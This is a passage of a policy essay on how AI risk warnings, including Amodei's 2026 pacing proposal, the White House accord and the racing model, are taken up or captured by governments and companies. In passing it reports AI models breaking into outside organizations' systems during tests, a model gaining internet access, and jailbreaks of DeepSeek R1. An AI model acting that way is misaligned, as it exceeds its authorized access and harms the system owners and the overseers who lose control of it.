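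Amodei might still have failed if he had left China out, because Trump had opposed new rules for AI since 2025 and would have raised the subject of China himself. There is a stronger case that the chip proposals lost him support in Beijing, which he needed for his third step. The journalist Alex Shultz thought Amodei was stirring up an AI cold war while denying it. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) notes that Amodei had cheerfully told CBS he had "a hawkish position on China".

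### The White House accord

On September 29, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an agreement on AI safety. The other signers of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and sell frontier models should have four layers of control:

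- Staff monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. They look for dangers involving hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure that models do not break into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
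- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the accord created no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported, according to Axios, that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the company's models first hacked outsiders, and that executives had dismissed them. A board committee that heard directly from the safety staff might have acted on those warnings. If the companies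 keep their promises, more people will be looking for such problems, and directors will find it harder to claim they didn't know.

But the accord includes no penalties and doesn't limit how fast a company may improve its models, which was the main thing Amodei had asked for. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, had already explained why penalties matter in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), which took up Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the government supervisors who work inside banks. Banks admit the supervisors because the law requires it, and banks that resist face large fines. Without that legal pressure, Karpf expected something closer to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had approved its books while earning large fees from it.

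Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He thought evaluators who earned a fifth as much for similar work would eventually apply for jobs at the company, while those who earned as much would be taking money from the people they were supposed to check. He quoted another critic, SE Gyges, who said Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR, the non-profit evaluator Amodei had named. METR has reasons to protect its reputation, since nobody would value its approval if it missed an obvious danger, but the same incentive did not stop Andersen from failing as an auditor.

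Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who co-chaired Trump's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He also asked Congress to put the new name into law. Aschenbrenner, Coxon and many others had used the word for a future AI that people might be unable to control. Officially, it now covers every AI product, including the chatbot that Trump introduced that morning as a new way to access federal services. The change will make warnings about superintelligence harder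 to express in government documents, whether or not anyone intended it.

### A hotline with China

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in the United States on September 24. Afterwards the White House announced steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Trump would not need a hotline if he literally thought the danger was a hoax, so his posts were probably a poor guide to what his administration believed.

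A hotline can stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack, but does not limit what either country builds. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, nine years before their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles. Trump seemed uninterested in going further. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on October 2 that he had turned down wider cooperation despite the progress at the summit.

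In November Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal and a much more authoritative source than Global Times, published a warning similar to Amodei's. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

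The essay weakens the claim that China would never take such a danger seriously. It does not show that China would accept limits on its own companies, and a party journal may warn about AI partly to justify tighter control at home. Still, Amodei's plan depended on China's willingness to talk, and there was better reason to test that in November than in September.

### Laws and speed limits

In November, Amodei asked Congress for the binding rules that the accord lacked. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a wider requirement to pace the frontier. He said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily.

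| | September essay | White House accord | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Evaluators with employee-like access | An independent auditor or evaluator | Embedded evaluators, plus testing and audits |
| Speed | Agreed limits among companies in democracies | No limit | Speed limits on AI that improves itself |
| Legal force | Voluntary for Anthropic, with a request that governments bind the rest | Voluntary | Legislation |
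| China | Tighter chip controls, and coordination if possible | Not among the four layers | Chip controls remain, and coordination continues |

He again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thought companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He answered the suspicion that his company was simply racing by describing a "race to the top", which meant showing that careful practices were possible and using competition for staff and customers to make other companies copy them. He admitted that this worked best for the leading company, and that leading also sped up the whole field.

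Epoch AI, which had reviewed Claude Mythos, wrote in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a score above the earlier trend. This supports Amodei's claim that progress was speeding up, and lends some support to Ma's prediction that no company would slow down. One model cannot settle whether Ma was right, because pacing does not forbid releases and Anthropic may have done most of the work on the model before September. But outsiders had no way to tell how much faster Anthropic would have gone without its commitment. A company that says it is slowing down should publish information that lets others measure the slowdown, such as how long it held back a finished model and what it did in that time.

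OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company was reacting to its own failure, so it may well have paused even without Amodei's essay. The pause still shows that a leading AI company can stop this work for eleven days and stay in business.

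### What the companies stood to gain

Sacks blamed the warnings on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected to the midterm elections and the growing threat from open-source AI.

Some of the companies did coordinate, but fairly openly. OpenAI told reporters it had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google. Coxon fits the theory less well, because he accused both of his former employers of recklessness. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and he had argued against AI rules long before September.

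The experts and former officials who spoke to the Associated Press for the ABC News article had a more ordinary explanation, which was that the companies wanted to win public favour and write the safety rules for an unregulated market themselves, shortly before an election and before selling shares to the public. They thought the companies had treated Coxon's resignation as a chance to present themselves as the industry's cautious leaders. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause.

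Anthropic's record supports its reply. In June Amodei had called laws on transparency and controls on chips "not enough", though he wrote that nothing more had seemed possible, and in the same essay he had asked for compulsory testing. But in May Anthropic had urged policymakers to "accelerate democracies' adoption of AI", which would bring it customers. Faster use of existing models is compatible with slower development of new ones, but the two are hard to separate because customers pay for the next model.

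Karpf believed that Amodei's concern was sincere but argued that it came second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also argued that every proposal in the essay would benefit Anthropic. Altman nominally met Karpf's standard by saying OpenAI would postpone going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay may have cost it little.

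Karpf's claim that the proposals all favour Anthropic is strongest for the speed limits. Under a legal ceiling on how capable any model could be, Anthropic would reach the limit first and have to wait while its competitors caught up. Amodei instead proposed limiting how fast every company may advance, which would keep them in the same order and save the leader money it would have spent on racing. George Stigler's theory of regulation predicts that a leading company would prefer that kind of rule. Musk and Altman endorsed pacing although their companies would have stayed behind, so they either had another reason or valued the savings more than the chance to overtake Anthropic.

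Limits on the rate could still be the right policy. They would give researchers more time at every stage, whereas a ceiling would require governments to agree on which capabilities are too dangerous, and they have not done so. Karpf also overstates his case when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In the essay Karpf was reviewing, Amodei asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for Anthropic's competitors, and in Part 2 he proposed a law. Karpf, borrowing from Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, wanted the agency to enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm. That approach would be better suited to damage that has already happened than to a danger a year away.

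A different complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that militaries were already using AI systems to kill people, and that this was getting less attention. AlgorithmWatch, a German group that investigates automated decisions, had published a fuller version of this complaint in April. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who in 1953 decided to answer evidence about smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse, talking about future catastrophes so that discrimination and fake images seem minor.

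Kayser-Bril notes that some executives, including Musk, called for a moratorium in March 2023 and then did not observe it. He adds that European officials began to speak of existential risk that year, and later wanted to weaken the EU's AI law. But he concedes that he can only guess at the executives' intentions, and the order of events does not show that one caused the other. During the 2023 negotiations, European lawmakers kept the law's rules on present harms and added duties for the makers of the most powerful models. American states kept passing laws on fake images and chatbots throughout the debate over extinction. Concern about extinction does not seem to have stopped lawmakers from addressing other dangers.

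Shoker's narrower point is more convincing. The dangers Mascellino lists from the accord are hacking, biology, chemistry and models that get out of control. They do not include military use, surveillance or the data centres that many voters disliked. The companies and the White House agreed on a list of risks that left out their most awkward disputes. But the Associated Press counted uncontrolled hacking among the present harms from which the companies were distracting people, and one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down was a case of such hacking.

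### Scott Alexander's defence

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the companies against these theories in October. He was also defending his own views, since he has worried about AI for many years and co-wrote a well-known disaster scenario. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives three pieces of evidence that the warnings are not a scheme.

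Alexander begins with experts who do not work for the companies and are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. He also names people who gave up jobs or money to warn the public. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million. Coxon probably gave up millions as well.

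The 2024 survey is very good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, though people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it, and experts can be wrong together. It also cannot support Amodei's forecast about the next 6 to 12 months. More importantly, the careful critics do not claim that the companies invented the danger. Karpf could accept every number in the survey and still object that Anthropic was using a real danger to propose rules that suited it.

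Alexander then argues that the companies' leaders were worried long before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei, who was not working in technology, took part in a long debate about superintelligence, and a 62-page record of it survives. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would work with an international body. Hedley's suggestion is close to what Amodei proposed nine years later, and it is hard to explain as preparation for a share sale.

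The evidence is much better for Amodei than for the industry. Alexander quotes Hedley's account from the New Yorker, in which Brockman kept answering the proposal by asking how to raise more money and how to win. Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI in September 2026. He may have changed his mind in those nine years, but Amodei's beliefs in 2013 are not evidence either way. Old beliefs also cannot explain why a company publishes a warning in a particular week or chooses one remedy over another.

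Finally, Alexander argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Trump raised a similar point in his posts, asking when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He took this as a sign that something was wrong with the executives, while Alexander thinks it shows that they mean what they say. Alexander has the better explanation, since in the week of the essay Amodei angered a president whose administration had switched off two of his products in June, and technology shares fell.

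But the warnings did not turn out to hurt Anthropic. A warning can benefit the company that gives it, even if it would be foolish as a deliberate scheme. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. Such a warning is partly legal protection, since a company that discloses a risk is harder to sue over it. On November 19 Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), and by December 4 the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune (December 2026). Investors mainly wanted a share of a fast-growing business, and there is no way to tell whether the warnings attracted or repelled them.

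Together, Alexander's arguments refute the idea that Anthropic made up the danger to sell shares or win a monopoly. They don't rule out that a sincere man chose, from the remedies he could honestly defend, the ones easiest for his company to accept.

### What became of the request

Trump and Johnson rejected a slowdown outright, citing competition with China as opponents of AI rules had in 2025. Trump denied the danger, and neither man argued that AI was so dangerous that America had to build it first. Under the definition used for the earlier cases, their response counts as rejection of a warning rather than capture.

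The accord comes closer to capture. Coxon, Amodei and a series of hacking incidents had created public pressure for rules. The White House answered with a ceremony where the companies promised to supervise themselves, and Sacks then treated the promise as the solution. Amodei had asked for outside evaluators partly so that governments could enforce limits on speed. The accord included a version of his evaluators without the limits or the enforcement, and politicians who opposed a law could now cite it as a reason not to pass one. Amodei signed it anyway. Refusing might have lost Anthropic the administration's goodwill weeks before its share sale, but it would also have given the other companies one less reason to accept outside audits.

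Washington was firmer with China. The rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of Anthropic's share sale. Amodei had asked for limits of this kind, so officials did not misrepresent him. But he had wanted chip controls so that the United States could slow down without falling behind. If the controls work and American companies do not use the extra time for safety, that time will be wasted or will go toward a faster race.

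The request led Anthropic to let evaluators in, four competitors and the chip designer Nvidia to endorse outside audits, and the two governments to begin setting up a way to report accidents. Nobody had secured any of these when Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023. Amodei's forecast about a botnet will be easier to judge than the 2023 extinction statement, because the period he named ends in September 2027. If the forecast has not come true by then, he may have been wrong or the new precautions may have worked, and only people with access to the companies' records will be able to tell which.

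## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases contain nine warnings, because the atomic scientists gave two and the case covering biological weapons and the ozone layer includes one for each. The table applies the five questions to all nine.

| Warning | Accurate? | What its authors asked for | What governments did | Who gained | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
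| A German atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Reasonable in 1939, but Germany never came close | Einstein: a go-between and uranium. Frisch and Peierls: production | Little for two years, then the Manhattan Project, which outlasted its German rival | The US Army, and the American government with its monopoly | No |
| A nuclear arms race, 1944–46 | Yes | Talks with Moscow and international control | Offered a plan that cost the United States little | Officials who wanted to keep the monopoly | Partly, after August 1945 |
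| The missile gap, 1957–61 | No | Forces that could survive an attack, and shelters | Built 1,000 Minuteman missiles and very few shelters | The Air Force, missile makers, Democrats, the CIA | No |
| Cheap biological weapons, 1963–72 | Plausible | A White House study and a promise of no first use | The United States gave the weapons up and a treaty followed, which Moscow broke | Nixon, and the United States as a nuclear power | The science partly, Soviet compliance no |
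| Ozone loss, from 1974 | Yes | An end to CFC releases | Cut production, then ended it | The public, and makers of substitutes | Yes |
| Extinction and dangerous models, 2023–25 | Still open | Extinction statement: no measure. Altman: licences | No licences, and a campaign against state laws | AI companies | Hardly |
| Unsafe Chinese models, 2025–26 | Yes on weak safeguards, unproven on copying | Anthropic: mainly chip controls | Restricted remote use of chips and threatened sanctions | American makers of closed models | Safeguards yes, copying hardly |
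| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Yes on attacks, unclear on finding flaws | April: help with risks and an American lead. June: compulsory tests | Voluntary reviews, help for defenders, a short ban under export law | Anthropic, its partners, the NSA | Partly |
| Loss of control, autumn 2026 | Too early to tell | Outside evaluators, speed limits, chip controls | A voluntary accord and the chip rule | Companies that avoided a law | Hardly |

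Warnings were captured most clearly in the missile gap and the last year of the Manhattan Project. They were partly captured in OpenAI's 2025 lobbying, the use of safety findings against Chinese companies, and the White House accord. The warnings about ozone and biological weapons were mostly not captured. Four conditions might explain why some warnings were captured more than others: a named rival, secret evidence, a warning from someone who sells the remedy, and a warning with no specific request.

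### Testing the four conditions

Every captured warning involved a foreign rival, but so did most of the others. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that at the Senate hearing of May 2025, the Democrat Maria Cantwell spoke of winning against China much as the Republican Ted Cruz did. Since a rival was nearly always present, rivalry cannot explain why outcomes differ. Only the ozone warning involved no foreign rival, but ozone depletion was also the easiest danger to check and fairly cheap to remove, so nobody can tell which of these helped most.

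Two episodes break the pattern. Senators voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, despite hearing that such laws would help China win. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States greatly expanded its biodefence laboratories, although the FBI's eventual suspect was an American army scientist.

A warning could be used to argue for building AI faster even if it named no rival country. The signers of the 2023 extinction statement mentioned no country, but other people did. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang bought the day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War" and offered a five-point plan.

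Secrecy better explains why some warnings are wrong than why warnings become arguments for building faster. It helped the false belief in a missile gap persist, and open evidence makes such errors hard to sustain. But open evidence doesn't stop people from using a true warning to justify the wrong remedy. Anyone could repeat the jailbreaks that worked on DeepSeek's R1, yet people still cited its weak safeguards in support of measures that would not strengthen them. Nixon's advisers, meanwhile, assessed biological weapons in a secret paper, and the result was restraint.

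A warner's financial stake in the remedy does not by itself explain the outcome. Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Symington that the CIA was hiding Soviet missile tests, worked for a missile maker, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it warns about. But DuPont sold substitutes for CFCs, and the treaty it endorsed reduced the danger. The atomic scientists sold nothing, yet the project they had asked for continued after the reason for it was gone. Commercial interests seem to influence which remedy wins more than whether anyone raises an alarm, as the fate of the Gaither panel's shelters suggests.

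The extinction statement requested nothing, so the response to it cannot be compared with a request. This limits its value as evidence that vague warnings are prone to capture, although it seems to support that view. Detailed requests did not reliably fare better. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan was the most careful of the proposals, but Bernard Baruch rewrote it within three months. Its detail did at least let critics such as Henry Wallace show what was wrong with Baruch's version.

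How much a country or company would lose by holding back fits the table at least as well as any of these conditions. The United States had little use for biological weapons, and DuPont earned little from CFCs, whereas the bomb and AI are worth far more to whoever has them. But when the nine outcomes are already known, it is nearly always possible to find a condition that fits them.

Seven cases cannot settle the matter. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, so with nine warnings, at least seven combinations have no example. The four AI cases also overlap, since Anthropic appears in all of them and the later warnings respond to earlier ones. Most of the decisions were American. The worst problem is selection. Historians write about the missile gap because it went wrong, and hardly anybody writes about a warning that officials checked, dealt with sensibly and forgot. A single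 counterexample can show that a pattern isn't universal, but these cases cannot show how common capture is.

### Why a true demonstration can speed up a race

Capture happens only when someone misuses a warning, but a race can speed up even when everyone responds honestly to accurate information. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI.

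- Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

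Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They solved the model for teams that know no team's capability, not even their own, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's.

Suppose two teams are racing, μ is 2 and enmity is 1. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. If neither team knows either team's capability, both take full precautions. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would also add a point of risk in the half of races the team would have won anyway, so the team would gain nothing. A wins by 0.5 to 0.2, and there is no disaster.

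If each team knows only its own capability, in equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A still wins, now with a 25 percent chance of disaster.

If all capabilities are public, A can see that B is only 0.3 behind. B thinks A's success would be as bad as a disaster, so it would accept almost any risk for a chance of winning. To deny B that chance, A has to cut its own safety to 0.3, so that B could at most draw level even if it took no precautions. A wins again, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. In general, the leader's safety in the public case equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

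The same team wins each time, so the extra knowledge only makes the AI more dangerous without changing who builds it. The formulas also give the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities teams might have. With μ at 2, the results are as follows.

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
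| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With five hostile teams, the risk is already so high that ignorance lowers it only a little. The pattern also has an exception when enmity is low and cutting corners matters much more than skill. Teams that know everyone's capability are then safer than teams that know only their own, though teams that know nothing are still the safest.

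Published test results bring real developers closer to the situation in the last column. After the British institute reported how Claude Mythos Preview had performed, for example, any competitor could run similar tests and estimate how far behind it was. In the model, however, a leader that learns it is far enough ahead takes full precautions. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei make much the same case for a long American lead. Their critics doubt that a real leader would use its lead for safety, as the leader in the model automatically does. The United States kept ordering more missiles after it learned in 1961 that it was far ahead.

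The assumptions limit what the model can show. Teams cannot invest in greater capability, negotiate or answer to a regulator, and there is only one prize. The assumption that matters most for warnings is that teams know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds. When OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, other developers learned something about the danger as well as about OpenAI's progress. If they had underestimated that danger, the news should have made them more careful, and the model cannot represent this. Armstrong and colleagues added that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need. They proved that accurate information can do harm under fairly simple conditions, but not that it usually does.

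### The language of threats and the language of risk

Enmity is a fixed number in the model, but in politics it depends partly on how people talk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied twenty-five American documents, statements and articles from government bodies, technical experts and the press. They wanted to see which texts treated AI as a threat and which as a risk, in Olaf Corry's sense of those words, so they labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each came up.

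Two official documents differed sharply in their emphasis on regulation and militarization. In President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, regulation accounted for about 20 percent of the labels and militarization for less than 2 percent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation accounted for about 3 percent and militarization for about 11 percent. The commission mentioned China 696 times. Technical organizations and experts more often wrote about danger to humanity, although Aschenbrenner wrote about danger to the United States and the free world.

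Some of this contrast comes from differences in the kind of document. A national security commission writes about adversaries because that is its job, and an order that sets rules for agencies and companies will naturally mention regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make a similar point about institutions, and they consider it unproven that the party in power made the difference. Twenty-five texts that researchers chose themselves can illustrate two ways of talking about AI, but they cannot show that either one caused a policy.

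Guo and Zhang used a more mechanical method on official texts from the European Union, the United States and China. Their program moved a 15-word window across each text and recorded which words appeared together. It then scored each pair from 0 (they appear together no more often than by chance) to 1 (they always appear together). The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.52), "robustness" in the American ones (0.38) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.24).

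Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under one name: a product that must not injure anyone, a system that must work reliably, and a service that must not disturb social order. If they are right, officials in Washington and Beijing could read the same incident report, sent over their planned hotline, and disagree about what went wrong.

Guo and Zhang go further and argue that governments have no shared object to coordinate on, which seems too strong. "Health and safety" is a stock phrase in European product law, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so part of the difference is linguistic. They also acknowledge that official texts may not match what regulators do. Governments with very different legal traditions phased out CFCs by naming the chemicals, without first agreeing on a definition of safety.

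### What messages do to public opinion

In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans, some participants read a mock news article about AI's dangers. They rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important, on a seven-point scale, than participants who read only a definition of AI. An article about AI's benefits did not reduce support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a matching correlation from a survey in seven countries, where people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more strongly and political ideology made no difference.

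Warnings about extinction do not seem to make people forget AI's other harms, though some critics of AI companies fear they do. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but participants still worried more about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In one experiment, the headlines lowered their severity ratings for those harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but the effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with 4,800 people.

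There is less evidence about race messages. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes an experiment in which all participants first read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read an article urging America to invest heavily and stay ahead. Others read a warning of catastrophic war quoting Elon Musk, or a similar warning in which Stephen Hawking appealed to the common good of humanity. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing support for more military investment in AI by 27 percent.

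The call to stay ahead changed little, but the comparison group had also just read that a race was under way, so the experiment could not test whether talk of a race is harmful. The Hawking article may have failed because of the speaker, the appeal to humanity or chance.

Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, tested the effect of foreign ownership in a pilot with 199 Americans. Participants were less willing to encourage the use of a technology owned by a foreign country, by 0.58 points (standard deviation 1.10). The difference shrank to 0.39 and was no longer statistically significant in a second version of the analysis, so the evidence is only suggestive. Neither experiment measured whether talk of a race reduces support for safety rules.

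Polls have asked about that choice directly, and the answers depend on the wording. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. In Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62 percent of voters wanted strict rules even if these slowed innovation, and 20 percent preferred fewer rules. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters in April 2026 chose stricter rules even if this meant potentially losing the lead to China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar preference from a poll for a coalition of artists, who want copyright protection from AI companies. Many people evidently want both leadership and rules, and only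 polls that make them choose between the two can show which they would give up.

Americans may wrongly believe that a rival is ahead, as they did about Soviet missiles in 1960. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed them in late June, three times as many people said China was ahead in AI as said the United States was, though many were unsure. Government assessments that year rated Chinese models behind American ones. The Pew survey also found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered it important for the United States to lead in AI.

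These preferences may not have much influence. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out that people rank AI low among public problems, and that politicians and interest groups tend to decide such issues among themselves. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked which were most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. They work in advocacy and were looking for messages that would move people to act. Picking a message in a survey also takes much less effort than writing to a senator. Still, their result fits the Senate's vote on the moratorium, when senators' concerns included chatbots that harm children.

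### How far missiles are a guide to AI

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christian Ruhl and Haydn Belfield draw lessons for AI from both the bomb and the missile gap. They call the Manhattan Project and the American missile build-up mistaken sprints, because in each case the opponent was not racing. They do not blame the scientists of 1942, who had little intelligence to go on, and they accept that some sprints are justified. They advise finding out what the other side is doing before speeding up. They fear this will be harder with AI than with weapons, because software is difficult to verify and, as the AI expert Missy Cummings has argued, a country can easily fake progress.

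Part of the 2022 argument against an "AI gap" is out of date. It relied on American and allied dominance in chips, research and talent, but by 2026 Chinese companies were only months behind, so in this case the rival is competing.

A good objection to comparing AI with missiles is that a bluff like Khrushchev's would be hard to keep up about a model that outsiders can test. Nobody in Washington could test a Soviet missile in 1960, but anyone with enough computing power can download Kimi K3 and try it, and CAISI has measured several Chinese models against American ones.

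Benchmarks can measure what a rival's released models can do, but the missile gap forecasters were mostly wrong about numbers and intentions, not about what one missile could do. Benchmark scores don't show how many copies of a model a country can run, what its companies have not released or what its government intends. Analysts can better estimate the number of copies from chips and data centres, which they can count much as they once counted launch sites, though satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the computers inside are doing.

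Even good tests can mislead for a while, as the early comparisons of Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 did. Accurate information may also change policy less than Ruhl and Belfield hope. They think better intelligence could have delayed the American missile build-up, but the United States kept its orders for Minuteman missiles after the accurate count of 1961.

### Safer ways to give a warning

Independent testing is the best protection against exaggeration, but a public ranking also gives developers information that, in the racing model, makes the race more dangerous. Testers could publish whether a model's safeguards hold and whether it has crossed a dangerous threshold, and give exact scores only to people who need them. More evidence would then be secret, like the evidence Anthropic could not properly contest when the government recalled its models in June 2026. Releasing the full results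 after several months would be a reasonable compromise, since by then the ranking would be out of date.

When testers publish their methods, critics can repeat the work, as anyone could with the jailbreak test of R1. Tests about biological weapons are an exception, because publishing the questions could help an attacker. A second laboratory with the right clearance could repeat those tests, and the public could at least see how both laboratories scored the answers.

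Disclosing interests takes little effort, and readers should know who is paying. But knowing this can also lead them to reject accurate information. The CIA and the Air Force dismissed the most accurate counts of Soviet missiles because the services that produced them had an interest in a low number. Almost everyone who understands frontier AI has money, a career or a cause at stake, so it makes more sense to check an interested source against a second one than to ignore it.

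If a request is specific, the public can judge the response against it. The request should also include a condition for stopping, which both the Manhattan Project and Anthropic's case for chip controls lacked. A company that wants chip controls could say which Chinese safety measures would justify relaxing them and how much of the time gained it will spend on safety.

There is less evidence for speaking for humanity than for the other safeguards. Hawking's appeal had no clear effect in GovAI's experiment, and Matthew Meselson persuaded officials to give up biological weapons largely by arguing that doing so was to America's advantage. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that what people want to protect matters less than how they frame the threat and which measures they choose. For example, a government that fears biological terrorism may make AI companies limit what their models reveal about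 biology, which also protects other countries, while a government that mainly fears coming second has less reason to do this.

Some people would prefer fewer warnings about catastrophe. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to that editorial, and its title sums up the risk-assessment principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention.

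In 1939, Leo Szilard had good reason to ask other physicists to keep quiet about their research, but he failed because several laboratories could make the same discovery. AI developers are in a similar position. Two students reproduced GPT-2 within months, and Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos within a year.

Silence can also do harm. If Molina and Rowland had said nothing in 1974, companies would probably have gone on releasing CFCs for years longer. Silence would not remove the argument for a race either, since the supporters of the 2025 moratorium did not need the warnings. Developers can warn people about a dangerous ability without advertising their lead. For example, Anthropic could have announced what Mythos had done to other people's software and left out the charts comparing it with other models.
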